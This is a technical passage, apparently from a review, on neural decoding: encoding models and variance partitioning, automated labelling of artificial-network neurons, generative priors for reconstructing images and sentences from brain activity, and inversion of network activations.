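Structural and semantic features are correlated in natural films and photographs, so each can predict some of the activity that depends on the other. In the 2025 tutorial, a model that used only WordNet labels predicted responses in early visual and motion-sensitive areas as well as in category-selective areas. This result does not by itself show that the earliest stages of visual cortex represent meaning, because the correlation could explain it.

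Variance partitioning tests this by fitting three models, one with each feature space and one with both. The unique contribution of a space is the amount by which R² drops when one removes it from the joint model. Suppose a voxel in an early visual area has these test scores:

| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| Structural features only | 0.30 |
| Semantic features only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.32 |

The structural features uniquely contribute 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12, and the semantic features uniquely contribute 0.32 − 0.30 = 0.02. Either space can predict the shared remainder, 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.32 = 0.18, so 0.18 of the semantic model's 0.20 could come from structure. This analysis can't assign the shared part to either space. Doing so requires stimuli that break the correlation, such as objects from different categories with the same outline.

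Partitioning the explained variance among *m* feature spaces produces 2ᵐ − 1 parts, each hard to interpret, and requires fitting as many models. Dupré la Tour and colleagues analysed 22 feature spaces in 2022, which would have required more than four million models for every voxel. They instead fitted one joint model and divided its R² into one share per space.

The tutorial's joint model was fitted with banded ridge regression, which gives each feature space its own penalty λ. If a space adds little to the prediction for a voxel, cross-validation selects a large λ for it, and its weights shrink almost to zero. In this model, the WordNet features predicted activity only in category-selective areas, and the motion-energy features only in early and motion-sensitive areas. This split agrees with the one in the 2009 decoder, but the method is biased towards using fewer feature spaces. When two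 spaces are nearly redundant, it tends to keep the slightly better one and drop the other, so a space's low share of the prediction doesn't prove that the voxel doesn't respond to its features.

### From hand-built to learned features

People designed Gabor wavelets and WordNet labels, but since the 2010s researchers have increasingly taken features from artificial networks. They run a photograph through an image network, or a story through a language model, and use the activations of one layer as f(c). The rest of the method stays the same. A language model's activations differ between "a dog chases a man" and "a man chases a dog", so these features can in principle distinguish contents that an unordered list of words can't.

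*Neural encoding with unsupervised spiking convolutional neural network* reports better identification of the photographs from the 2008 experiment, using features learned by a spiking network, whose units send brief pulses as biological neurons do. The decoder identified 116 of 120 photographs for the first subject and 109 for the second, compared with 110 (92%) and 86 (72%) for the Gabor model. The large improvement for the second subject shows that noise alone did not limit the earlier score. A deeper network trained directly to predict the brain responses did about as well as the Gabor model, with 90% and 73%, so replacing designed features with learned ones doesn't guarantee better decoding.

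Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image–Neural Latent Representation Alignment*, also learned a mapping that starts from neural activity. They recorded roughly 10,000 V1 neurons per mouse and trained two networks together, one for images and one for neural responses, so that an image and the response to it produced similar outputs. Given a response, the system ranked the correct image first among 280 candidates 36.8% of the time, averaged over four mice (chance is 0.4%), and in the top five 60.5% of the time (chance is 1.8%). The system uses the similarity between outputs in place of a likelihood and doesn't predict the activity of individual neurons. It relied mainly on coarse visual structure, and categories and fine detail contributed little.

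Learned features are harder to interpret. The meaning of a large weight on the WordNet label "dog" is obvious, but interpreting a large weight on the 812th unit of an image network requires first working out what that unit does.

### Labels for the units of an artificial network

To find out what a unit in an artificial network responds to, researchers look for a text label, such as "dog noses", that fits its activations across many inputs. Here the inputs are known and the label is the content to decode. An encoding model predicts from the label which inputs activate the unit. Because the network gives the same activations on every run, the noise ceiling is 1, so measurement noise can't explain a poor prediction.

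MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes such labels for units in image networks, based on the image regions that activate each unit most strongly. The researchers trained it on human descriptions they collected for sets of these regions. *DeViL* (2023) reports that there were more than 50,000 descriptions, each based on a unit's top 15 images.

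A captioning model trained on these descriptions tends to produce vague labels, because people often write vague descriptions. MILAN corrects for this by dividing by the prior probability of the description. For a description *d* and a set of example regions *E*, *MAMI* (2024) gives the rule as

MILAN = argmax over *d* of [log p(d|E) − log p(d)]

Suppose the captioning model gives "animals" a probability of 0.20 and "dog noses" 0.05 for some unit, making "animals" four times as likely. But if 10% of all descriptions are "animals" and only 0.1% are "dog noses", dividing each probability by the description's overall frequency gives 0.20 / 0.10 = 2 for "animals" and 0.05 / 0.001 = 50 for "dog noses", so "dog noses" scores higher.

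By Bayes' rule, log p(d|E) − log p(d) equals log p(E|d) − log p(E), and log p(E) is the same for every description. MILAN therefore ranks descriptions by their likelihood, p(E|d), without fitting an encoding model. Removing the prior is reasonable because p(d) reflects how people write captions, which is weak evidence of how often units respond to animals or to dog noses.

Dividing fully by the prior can favor clumsy phrases. If such a phrase has a prior of one in ten million and the captioning model assigns it a probability of one in 100,000, its ratio is 100 and it beats "dog noses". Errors in such tiny probabilities can easily reach a factor of 100. MILAN therefore multiplies log p(d) by an adjustable weight λ, unrelated to the ridge penalty. *CoSy* (2024) describes this weight and the small language model, trained on the same human descriptions, that estimates p(d). The prior has its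 full influence at λ = 0 and none at λ = 1. In the example, "dog noses" overtakes "animals" once λ exceeds 0.30.

### Simulation scoring and its successors

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, built an explicit encoding model for labels. They showed GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron (a single unit) in the older language model GPT-2 XL, and GPT-4 wrote a label. GPT-4 then acted as a simulator, predicting from the label how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of a text. The label's score was the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations âₜ and the true ones aₜ:

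r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(âₜ − m) / √[Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² × Σₜ (âₜ − m)²]

where ā and m are the means of the true and predicted activations. As in the 2008 identification experiment, the correlation takes the place of a likelihood, and there is no prior over the candidates.

Most labels scored poorly. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* gives an average score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. Bills and colleagues also searched for high-scoring directions across many neurons, and those averaged 0.718. That average is hard to interpret because the search selected directions for their scores, not their role in the network. High-scoring labels could also be inaccurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues examined the 0.6% of neurons whose labels GPT-4 itself rated best. The labels had a precision of 0.64, so about a third of the activations they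 implied did not occur.

The research group EleutherAI notes that simulation scores also tend to favour labels that are too broad. For example, a neuron might respond to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If a sample of 100 tokens contains four instances of "stop", and two of them activate the neuron equally, the label "the word stop" has a correlation of 0.70, although half of its positive predictions are wrong. If the sample contains only the two instances that activate the neuron, the correlation is 1.

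Simulation also takes a lot of compute, since the model must predict a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2024) introduced two tests that take less compute and need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, a language model reads the label and a passage and judges whether the passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the label.

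By 2025, researchers commonly combined several measures. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses detection and fuzzing, and it also tests whether examples written from a label activate the feature, which exposes labels that are too broad. It also checks whether the label matches the text the network produces when an experimenter strengthens the feature. Simulation is still used alongside other measures, for example in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which concludes that most of the variance in such scores comes from choices in the scoring pipeline.

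Some of those choices let a scorer do well without reading the label. Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that OpenAI's files for the 2023 benchmark list each neuron's most activating passages first. A rule that predicts activity throughout the first five passages had a correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen devised the rule after seeing the data, so its score is somewhat optimistic. On ordinary text cut at random points, a commercial model reached a correlation of 0.331 with the true labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Simulation can therefore measure something real about a label, provided that a scorer can't predict the activations from how the test passages are presented.

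### Training a model to predict the label

Searching for the label with the best simulation score requires many predictions for every feature. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write the label directly. The model receives the feature's direction vector in place of a word and outputs a description. This makes the trained model a direct decoder, with the encoding model used to define and check good labels.

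The researchers used sparse autoencoder features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B and existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public database. They tested the trained models on 1,550 held-out features. A language model scored how closely each new label matched the existing one, and a simulator measured how well the new label predicted activations. Both scores are out of 100.

| Source of the label | Match to existing label | Simulation score |
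|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| Most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| Existing label | 100 | 43.3 |

The trained Llama model did much better than copying the label of the most similar feature, so it had learned more than a lookup table. It even predicted activations slightly better than the existing labels did, which Li and colleagues attribute to errors in those labels. Llama also described its own features better than Qwen3-8B did. Model size doesn't explain this, because the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9% on matching the existing labels when it had to learn the translation between the two models' activations from scratch. Starting from a translation fitted in advance raised this score to 74.1%. When trained on 1,024 features per layer, 0.8%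 of the total, the smaller Llama model reached 71% of its final score for matching existing labels and 80% of its final simulation score.

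## Image generators and language models as priors in brain decoding

A fitted encoding model provides the likelihood, but a Bayesian decoder also needs a prior over content. The 2009 decoder used an image library as its prior, so it could only return existing photographs. Later researchers used priors that also cover images and sentences nobody has collected. They can calculate the posterior exactly with a Gaussian prior, but it describes natural images poorly. Image generators and language models produce much more realistic content, but the decoders that use them only approximate the posterior or don't compute one.

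### A linear encoding model with a Gaussian prior

The posterior has an exact formula when the encoding model is linear and both the noise and the prior are Gaussian. Write the image as a vector *x* with one entry per pixel. The encoding model predicts the activations Wᵀx, with noise covariance Σ. The prior has mean *m*, the average image, and covariance *R*, which records how much each pixel varies and how far pairs of pixels vary together. The posterior is then also Gaussian, with covariance *S* and mean x̂:

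S = (R⁻¹ + WΣ⁻¹Wᵀ)⁻¹

x̂ = m + S W Σ⁻¹ (h − Wᵀm)

The decoder starts from the average image, predicts the activations it would evoke, and corrects the image using the difference between the measured and predicted activations. A Gaussian peaks at its mean, so x̂ is also the MAP estimate.

With one pixel, one voxel, a prior mean of 0 and a weight of 1, the formula reduces to

x̂ = h × r / (r + σ²)

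where *r* is the prior variance and σ² the noise variance. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the voxel reads 3. If the noise variance is 4, the estimate is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, close to the prior mean. If the noise variance is 0.25, the estimate is 3 × 1/1.25 = 2.4, close to the reading. The posterior variance, rσ²/(r + σ²), is 0.8 in the noisy case and 0.2 in the other.

A prior can also fill in parts of the image that no voxel measured. For example, a second pixel might have the same prior variance as the first and a correlation of 0.8 with it, but no voxel that responds to it. When the less noisy voxel's response is 3, the estimate is 2.4 for the first pixel and 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92 for the second. The second estimate relies on the correlation in the prior, so its posterior variance is larger, at 0.49 compared with 0.20.

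*Gaussian mixture models and semantic gating improve reconstructions from human brain activity* (Schoenmakers, Güçlü and colleagues, 2015) used a linear Gaussian model to reconstruct handwritten letters from V1 activity. Three people each saw 360 characters, 60 each of B, R, A, I, N and S, and the researchers kept 72 for testing. They computed the prior from 4,200 other characters in the same handwriting database.

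For comparison, the researchers trained a direct decoder that predicted each pixel from the voxels by ridge regression. They measured the structural similarity (SSIM) between each reconstruction and its original, a score that is 1 for identical images. Summed over the 72 test images, the direct decoder's scores were only 1.44, 0.29 and 0.41 for the three participants. The Bayesian decoder with a single Gaussian prior did significantly better on the same scans.

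### Gaussian mixtures, with meaning selecting the component

A single Gaussian treats the average of all letters as the most probable image, although that average is a blur that resembles none of them. A mixture gives each category its own Gaussian:

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; mₖ, Rₖ)

Here πₖ is the prior probability of category *k*. The decoder computes a separate posterior mean for each category, along with the probability of the category itself:

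p(k|h) ∝ πₖ N(h; Wᵀmₖ, WᵀRₖW + Σ)

The Gaussian in the second formula is the likelihood of the activations, averaged over all images in the category. Its covariance includes the variation among those images and the measurement noise.

Suppose a pixel has mean brightness 0 in one letter and 4 in another, with variance 1 within each letter, and the two letters are equally common. A voxel's response measures the pixel's brightness with noise variance 1, and the measured value is 2.5. The second letter is then exp(1), or 2.7, times as likely as the first, so its probability is 0.73. The estimated brightness is 1.25 if the image shows the first letter and 3.25 if it shows the second. A single Gaussian fitted to both letters, with mean 2 and variance 5, gives 2.42, which is unusual for either letter. Averaging the two estimates by their probabilities also gives an intermediate value of 2.71. Schoenmakers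 and colleagues chose the most probable category because they had found that this gave better reconstructions than averaging.

The category priors πₖ can incorporate evidence about meaning. In what Schoenmakers and colleagues call semantic gating, a classifier estimates the probability of each category from activity in a higher visual area, and the decoder uses these probabilities instead of equal priors. If the classifier favours the first letter in the example by four to one, the second letter's probability drops from 0.73 to 0.40, and the decoder's estimate changes from 3.25 to 1.25.

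The mixture gave significantly better reconstructions than the single Gaussian. It assigned the correct letter to 55.6%, 41.7% and 63.9% of the test images for the three participants, compared with 17% expected from guessing. A direct classifier trained on the same V1 activity did about as well, with 54.2%, 44.4% and 51.4%.

Semantic gating provided only a small further improvement (p = 0.014). The researchers had designed the scans to cover V1, so they had to use V2, the next stage of visual processing, as their "higher" area. The experiment is therefore a weak test of how much activity related to meaning could help. Such activity could have helped with about ten of the 72 test characters, which resembled characters from a different category in the prior so closely that even a noiseless V1 recording could have led to the wrong letter.

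When the researchers extended the prior to every letter in the database, which has no X, accuracy fell to 30.6%, 16.7% and 45% (chance is 4%). The decoder had rarely confused "I" with the other five letters, but with the larger prior it sometimes mistook "I" for "T". Part of the original accuracy therefore came from limiting the prior to six letters.

The components can be defined without human labels. Schoenmakers and colleagues also grouped the prior images by visual similarity alone, and reconstruction scores peaked at around 600 groups. With more than about 20 groups, the output started to converge on a single image from the prior. With 4,200 groups, each image was its own group, which makes the prior equivalent to an image library. The scores were then no longer significantly better than with a single Gaussian.

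### Ranking images from a generator

Natural photographs vary too much for a manageable number of Gaussians to describe. An image generator is a network trained to turn random numbers into images that resemble real photographs. It implicitly defines a prior because it produces some images more often than others. Sampling from this prior is easy, but for most generators the probability of a given image is hard to calculate.

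In *BigGAN-based Bayesian reconstruction of natural images from human brain activity*, Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2020) reused the scans from the earlier photograph experiments but replaced the image library with a generator called BigGAN. BigGAN's input is 120 random numbers and one of the 1,000 categories used in ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

A classifier first assigns each scan to one of ten broad categories, which a hand-made table maps to a set of ImageNet categories. The generator then produces about 100,000 images from those ImageNet categories. Encoding models predict the V1, V2 and V3 responses to each image, and the decoder ranks the images by the squared difference between predicted and measured responses.

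This procedure comes close to computing a posterior. If the images x₁, x₂ and so on are samples from the prior, one can approximate the posterior by giving each a weight proportional to its likelihood:

p(xᵢ|h) ≈ p(h|xᵢ) / Σⱼ p(h|xⱼ)

Qiao and colleagues instead return the images that fit best. If the noise is equal and independent across voxels, the top image is the sample with the highest likelihood. Common kinds of image have more chances to rank first because the generator produces more of them, but the ranking itself doesn't use prior probabilities.

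The method uses the semantic evidence in a less Bayesian way. The classifier picks a single category, so every other category gets a probability of zero. For the first subject, it was right only about 46% of the time. It also uses V1, V2 and V3 along with two higher areas, so noise in the early areas can affect both the choice of category and the ranking of images.

Without the classifier, the encoding models selected images that had the right layout but could come from any category. For a photograph of open ground in front of shady trees, one of the top matches contained a zebra. Using the predicted category raised the average SSIM of the top-ranked image from 0.322 to 0.343. When the predicted category was wrong, the layout of the reconstructions still resembled that of the target.

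Qiao and colleagues also report better results with generated candidates than with a search through ImageNet photographs. However, BigGAN cannot produce every natural image. Its outputs vary less than real photographs, and its categories fit this experiment poorly. For example, the researchers had to use images of websites, street signs and menus for the category "inorganic texture".

Random sampling is also inefficient. If a good match required only that each of BigGAN's 120 random numbers have the right sign, a random draw would succeed about once in 10³⁶ tries. Qiao and colleagues suggest using the gradient of the encoding error to adjust the numbers step by step instead.

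### A denoising network as a prior

In *Fixational Eye Movements Enhance the Precision of Visual Information*, Wu, Brackbill and colleagues (2024) searched directly for the image with the highest posterior probability instead of ranking samples. They showed thousands of greyscale photographs to isolated macaque retinas and recorded electrical spikes from several hundred ganglion cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain. Their encoding model predicts the probability that a cell spikes at each moment from the image, the cell's recent spikes and its neighbours' spikes.

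The prior came from a network trained to remove noise from photographs. Such a network contains information about which images are probable, because removing noise means moving an image towards more probable ones. For Gaussian noise of variance σ², the denoiser *D* with the smallest average squared error satisfies

D(y) = y + σ² ∇ log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability density of noisy images and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which log p(y) rises fastest. In the one-pixel example with prior variance 1, noise variance 4 and a reading of 3, noisy readings have a total variance of 5, so the gradient is −3/5. The denoised value is 3 − 4 × 3/5 = 0.6, the same as the posterior mean.

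The decoder alternates between changing the image to fit the spikes better and passing it through the denoiser. The result approximates the MAP image. Wu and colleagues measured quality with MS-SSIM, a version of structural similarity that compares images at several scales.

| Decoder | MS-SSIM in four retinal preparations |
|---|---|
| Full encoding model, denoiser prior | 0.685, 0.652, 0.660, 0.652 |
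| Full encoding model, Gaussian prior | 0.612, 0.573, 0.577, 0.565 |
| Simpler encoding model, denoiser prior | 0.635, 0.613, 0.597, 0.603 |
| Linear direct decoder | 0.624, 0.616, 0.578, 0.575 |
| Neural-network direct decoder | 0.689, 0.683, 0.651, 0.653 |

Replacing the denoiser with a Gaussian prior lowered the score by 0.07 to 0.09, and simplifying the encoding model lowered it by 0.04 to 0.06. The neural-network direct decoder was about as accurate as the Bayesian one, but it had about 240 million parameters, compared with 1.5 million for the encoding model.

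Because the likelihood was separate from the prior, Wu and colleagues could test assumptions about the retina without retraining the prior. MS-SSIM for briefly flashed images fell by 0.023 to 0.037 when the encoding model assumed that cells respond independently of their neighbours' spikes. The researchers also jittered the images to imitate small eye movements. Inferring the movements and the image together from the spikes gave scores of 0.677, 0.652 and 0.638 in three preparations. These scores were close to those with known movements (0.685, 0.656 and 0.646) and higher than those of a decoder that assumed a still eye (0.642, 0.617 and 0.615).

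### Diffusion pipelines that decode layout and meaning separately

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. A latent diffusion model does this on a compressed code for the image, which a second network turns into pixels. Users can steer the process with a description of the desired content, or start it from a rough picture instead of noise alone.

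Ozcelik and VanRullen (2023) used both options in *Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion*. They worked with the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains high-resolution fMRI scans from eight people who viewed thousands of photographs of complex scenes. They used data from the four who completed every session. Each had a separate training set of 8,859 images, and all four shared a test set of 982.

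Ridge regression first predicts 91,168 numbers from the scan, and an image autoencoder turns these numbers into a blurry picture of the layout. Two more regressions predict the CLIP features of the photograph and of its caption. CLIP is a pair of networks trained to give a photograph and its caption similar vectors. The pipeline then adds noise to the compressed code of the blurry picture for 37 of 50 steps, and a generator called Versatile Diffusion removes the noise, guided by both sets of CLIP features.

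The added noise determines how strongly the decoded layout constrains the result. After *t* steps, the code is

zₜ = √ᾱₜ z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

where z₀ is the original code, ε is random noise and ᾱₜ falls towards zero as the steps continue. At ᾱₜ = 0.1, for example, the code contains 0.32 of the layout signal and 0.95 of the noise, and the generator has to supply much of what the noise hides.

This pipeline's regressions predict features from voxels, and no part of it predicts voxel responses from the finished image. It therefore has no likelihood for the image and doesn't compute a posterior over images given the scan. The generator makes the output look natural, as a prior would, but it treats the decoded features as given. In the Gaussian formula, the noise variance sets the balance between scan and prior. Here that balance depends partly on fixed settings, such as the 37 steps and the relative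 weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for the photograph and caption features. The pipeline still accounts for noise to some extent, because ridge regression gives less extreme predictions when the voxels are noisy.

*HAVIR*, by Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), also uses Versatile Diffusion but decodes layout and meaning from different parts of the brain, much like the 2009 decoder. It predicts the layout from 4,494 to 5,917 voxels in V1, V2 and V3, depending on the person, and the CLIP features from 17,197 to 21,721 voxels in other visual areas. Like Ozcelik and VanRullen's Brain-Diffuser, it joins a direct decoder to a generator.

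Lu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Versatile Framework with Semantic and Structural guidance for Image Reconstruction*, start with meaning and then correct the layout. Stable Diffusion, another latent diffusion model, generates a first image from caption features and a rough image code, both decoded from the scan. The researchers also decode features from shallow layers of CLIP, which mainly capture visual structure. They then repeatedly adjust the generator's inputs to reduce

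L = Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (Φᵢ(x) − ẑᵢ)‖²

where Φᵢ(x) are the features of the generated image at layer *i*, ẑᵢ are the features decoded from the brain, and Mᵢ is a mask that keeps the 25% of features that linear decoders predict best. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry.

This loss resembles a Gaussian log-likelihood, but it compares the image with features that another model inferred from brain activity, not with the activity itself. It also weights all the retained features equally, however noisy they are. Lu and colleagues report that the method improved structural scores with little effect on semantic ones, both in fMRI and in two faster but spatially coarser kinds of recording, electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG).

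### Accuracy on the Natural Scenes Dataset

Zhang and colleagues compared HAVIR with five earlier systems (MindEye, MindBridge, NeuroPictor, Psychometry and BrainGuard) on the Natural Scenes Dataset. The table shows five of their eight measures. Pixel correlation and SSIM compare the images directly, and the other three compare features from the named image networks.

| System | Pixel correlation | SSIM | AlexNet, layer 5 | Inception | CLIP |
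|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEye (2023) | 0.309 | 0.323 | 98.7% | 93.8% | 94.1% |
| MindBridge (2024) | 0.148 | 0.259 | 95.3% | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| NeuroPictor (2024) | 0.229 | 0.375 | 98.4% | 94.5% | 93.3% |
| Psychometry (2024) | 0.297 | 0.340 | 98.6% | 95.8% | 96.8% |
| BrainGuard (2025) | 0.313 | 0.330 | 97.8% | 96.1% | 96.4% |
| HAVIR (2025) | 0.327 | 0.332 | 98.1% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

HAVIR came first on only two of the eight measures, pixel correlation and Inception, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it outperforms existing methods. No other system led on more than two. MindEye, from 2023, still had the best scores on both AlexNet measures, so by these measures progress since then has been modest and uneven.

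Scores above 95% on this dataset usually come from two-way comparisons, where guessing gives 50%, so they don't imply nearly perfect reconstruction. The score is the share of comparisons in which the reconstruction's features match the true image better than they match another test image. At 96.4%, an average of about 35 of the other 981 test images would match better than the true one. The low pixel correlations show that much of the visual detail is wrong, and some of the convincing detail in such reconstructions comes from the generator.

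### Using relations between categories

In 2016, Huth and colleagues built a direct decoder for films that used WordNet's hierarchy of categories, in which a station wagon is a kind of car and a car is a kind of motor vehicle. Separate decoders for each label could produce contradictions, such as a scene that probably contains a car but probably doesn't contain a vehicle.

Their method, hierarchical logistic regression, prevents this by decoding each category on the condition that its parent category is present. In a simplified hierarchy,

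p(station wagon | h) = p(vehicle | h) × p(car | vehicle, h) × p(station wagon | car, h)

If the three factors are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the probability of a car is 0.40 and that of a station wagon is 0.12. A category can never be more probable than its parent. The researchers fitted the factor for cars using only the moments of film that contained a motor vehicle, so this part of the model learned to distinguish cars from other motor vehicles.

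The decoder also uses the frequencies in its training films, although it has no prior over whole scenes. The researchers pulled each conditional probability towards the category's frequency among scenes that contain its parent:

p* = (p + ηp₀) / (1 + η)

With a model output of 0.95, a training frequency p₀ of 0.05 and an η of 0.5, the result is 0.65. The researchers chose η by testing on held-out film. The method doesn't capture relations outside the hierarchy, such as how dogs and leashes tend to appear together.

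The seven participants watched two hours of film clips for training and nine minutes of new clips for testing. The researchers averaged brain responses over ten viewings of the test clips to reduce noise. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the decoder gives a higher score to a random moment that contains the category than to one that doesn't. Chance is 0.5. In one participant, the AUC was 0.918 for "talk", 0.911 for "animal", 0.758 for "vehicle" and 0.694 for "thing".

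The hierarchy helps only if related categories evoke similar brain responses. Huth and colleagues tested this by checking whether a category was easier to distinguish from its siblings than from everything else, which would suggest that the brain doesn't group the siblings together. Among the 479 categories they could test, 17 WordNet links failed this test. One linked "plant" to "organism", whose other members are all animate. Another linked "body of water" to "thing", which also contains "body part". The decoder detected "body of water" and "body part" accurately but "thing" poorly.

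### Language models as priors over sentences

Language models provide for sentences what Huth and colleagues lacked for films, an estimate of how probable each combination is. *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* (2022) combined such a model with a direct decoder to let a person with severe paralysis spell sentences. A classifier read the intended letters from neural activity, and the system looked for the sentence *s* with the highest value of

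p_nc(s|X) × p_lm(s)^α × |s|^β

where *X* is the neural activity, p_nc is the classifier's probability for the letters and p_lm is the language model's probability for the words. The factor |s|^β adjusts for sentence length. The language model was simple, estimating each word's probability from the previous two.

The exponent α controls the strength of the prior. Suppose the classifier gives "I want a bet" a probability of 0.6 and "I want a bed" 0.4, while the language model gives them 0.001 and 0.01. With α = 1, the products are 0.0006 and 0.004, so the decoder chooses "bed". With α = 0.1, they are 0.30 and 0.25, so it chooses "bet". Strict Bayesian decoding would use a likelihood instead of the classifier's probability and set α to 1. The classifier's probability already reflects how often each letter occurred in training, so multiplying it by a prior can count those frequencies twice.

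There are too many possible sentences to score them all, so systems of this kind use beam search, which builds sentences piece by piece and keeps only the best few partial sentences at each step. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* (2025) uses beam search to combine decoded syllables and tones with a language model trained on the same fixed set of sentences used in the experimental tasks. Such a prior can raise accuracy considerably, but the gain may not carry over to free conversation.

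### Decoding continuous language from fMRI

In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) combined a language model with an encoding model instead of a classifier. Three people each listened to stories in the scanner for 16 hours. The researchers converted the words in the stories into language-model features and used ridge regression to predict each voxel's response from those features.

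To decode a new recording, the system keeps a set of candidate word sequences, the beam, and repeats four steps:

1. A separate model estimates from auditory areas when new words occurred.
2. The language model proposes likely next words for each sequence in the beam.
3. The encoding model predicts the fMRI response to each extended sequence and calculates the likelihood of the measured response.
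4. The decoder keeps the sequences with the highest likelihoods and discards the rest.

Suppose the beam holds "she drove" and "he walked", and the extended sequences have log-likelihoods of −14.0 for "she drove home", −17.0 for "she drove fast", −14.5 for "he walked home" and −16.0 for "he walked away". A beam of size two keeps the two sequences that end in "home". Keeping several candidates matters because fMRI responses are slow. At two words per second, the responses to about 20 words overlap if each lasts ten seconds, so later measurements can still move the second-ranked sequence into first place.

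The language model acts much like the image library. It excludes improbable continuations, and the encoding model ranks the rest. Unlike the library, the language model can produce new sentences. The search only approximates the posterior maximum, because it can discard the beginning of the correct sentence before the relevant evidence is available.

The decoded text usually captured the gist but not the exact words. For example, when a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". In a note on the preprint, Matuschak gives the word error rate as 0.92 to 0.94 and calls this measure misleading for a decoder of meaning. Word error rate is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the original. Here only "yet" matches, so there are nine errors for seven words and the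 rate is 1.29, although the two sentences are clearly related. Tang and colleagues therefore also measured similarity in meaning, and the decoder scored above chance for most of the test story.

The same decoders produced text related to the story or film when participants imagined telling a story or watched silent films. Because the encoding model was trained on speech, this suggests some of the voxels respond to similar meanings whether they are heard, imagined or seen. Performance fell when participants resisted, for instance by silently naming animals. Decoders trained on other people's scans performed barely above chance.

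### Other participants and recalled videos

Tang and Huth addressed the last problem in *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2025). They trained decoders on several reference participants, then learned a mapping between those people's brain responses and a new person's. The new person needed only about an hour in the scanner. Even if they watched silent films instead of listening to speech during that time, the decoded text was related in meaning to the story they later heard. This matters for people with brain injuries, who may have trouble understanding the hours of speech needed for ordinary training.

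In *Neural Decoding as Cognitive Inference*, Guo, Jing and colleagues (2026) also tested decoders on people whose data they hadn't used in training. Their prior describes brain activity instead of content. It constrains which spatial patterns of activity are plausible, using patterns determined by the shape of the cortex, similar to the vibration patterns of a drum. A generator then produces text or images from the inferred representation.

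In four language datasets, the median similarity in meaning between decoded and true sentences ranged from 0.559 to 0.638, significantly higher than for an earlier system and for random output. Guo and colleagues compare tests on new people across four datasets, but these tests involved choosing among two to five labels, such as emotions or imagined movements, so success on them doesn't show that the system could write accurate sentences for a new person.

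*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) decodes descriptions of short videos from six people's fMRI scans. Linear decoders predict a language model's features for a caption of the video. A second language model then proposes word changes to a candidate description, and the system keeps the changes that bring its features closer to the decoded ones. After many rounds, this produces a readable sentence. Like the image pipeline of Lu and colleagues, the method searches for content that matches decoded features and doesn't calculate the likelihood of the scan.

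The descriptions were specific enough to identify the correct video among 100 candidates about half the time, compared with 1% for guessing. When participants recalled videos from memory, the best results reached about 40%. The method also worked without activity from the brain's main language areas, so it didn't depend on participants putting the videos into words.

Decoding language from EEG and MEG is harder than from fMRI because the signals are noisy and blur activity from different parts of the brain. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (2025) used recordings from 723 people to predict a vector for each word, then ranked the vocabulary by similarity to that vector. For "night", the top five words after averaging over recordings were "night", "evening", "hour", "week" and "bed". The errors are close in meaning to the correct word, as in the fMRI results.

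*Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) decodes only a few keywords from the EEG of people reading sentences, and a language model writes a full sentence around them. The paper reports that the keywords carry information about the specific sentence that the language model could not supply by itself. The words connecting the keywords come mostly from the language model, so a fluent sentence can be wrong about who did what to whom even if every keyword is right.

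## Recovering the input from an artificial network's activations

Decoding from an artificial network doesn't require fitting an encoding model, because anyone with the weights can calculate a layer's activations Φ(x) exactly for any image or text *x*. An input either produces the observed activation *h* or it doesn't, so the posterior is the prior restricted to the inputs for which Φ(x) = h.

The remaining uncertainty comes from the information the layer discards. Suppose a unit adds the brightness of two pixels and its activation is 4. The pixels could be 2 and 2, 0 and 4, or even 100 and −96. All three pairs fit the activation equally well, so choosing between them requires a prior.

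### Inversion as a search for the most probable input

In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014), the researchers looked for an image whose activations match a target *h* by minimising

‖Φ(x) − h‖² + λR(x)

where R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images and λ is its strength. They call this regularised regression, but the penalty is equivalent to a prior, as in ridge regression, this time over images instead of weights. If each unit has a small Gaussian error of variance σ² and the prior is p(x) ∝ exp(−R(x)), the objective is the negative log posterior multiplied by 2σ², apart from a constant, with λ = 2σ². The image that minimises it is therefore the MAP estimate. The network has no such error. Here σ² only sets how much mismatch the search accepts in exchange for a more natural image.

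In the example with two pixels, let R be the sum of their squares. The best value for each pixel is 4 / (2 + λ). With λ = 0.1, both pixels are about 1.90 and their sum is close to the target of 4. With λ = 2, both are 1 and the sum is half the target. With λ = 0, every pair that adds up to 4 is equally good.

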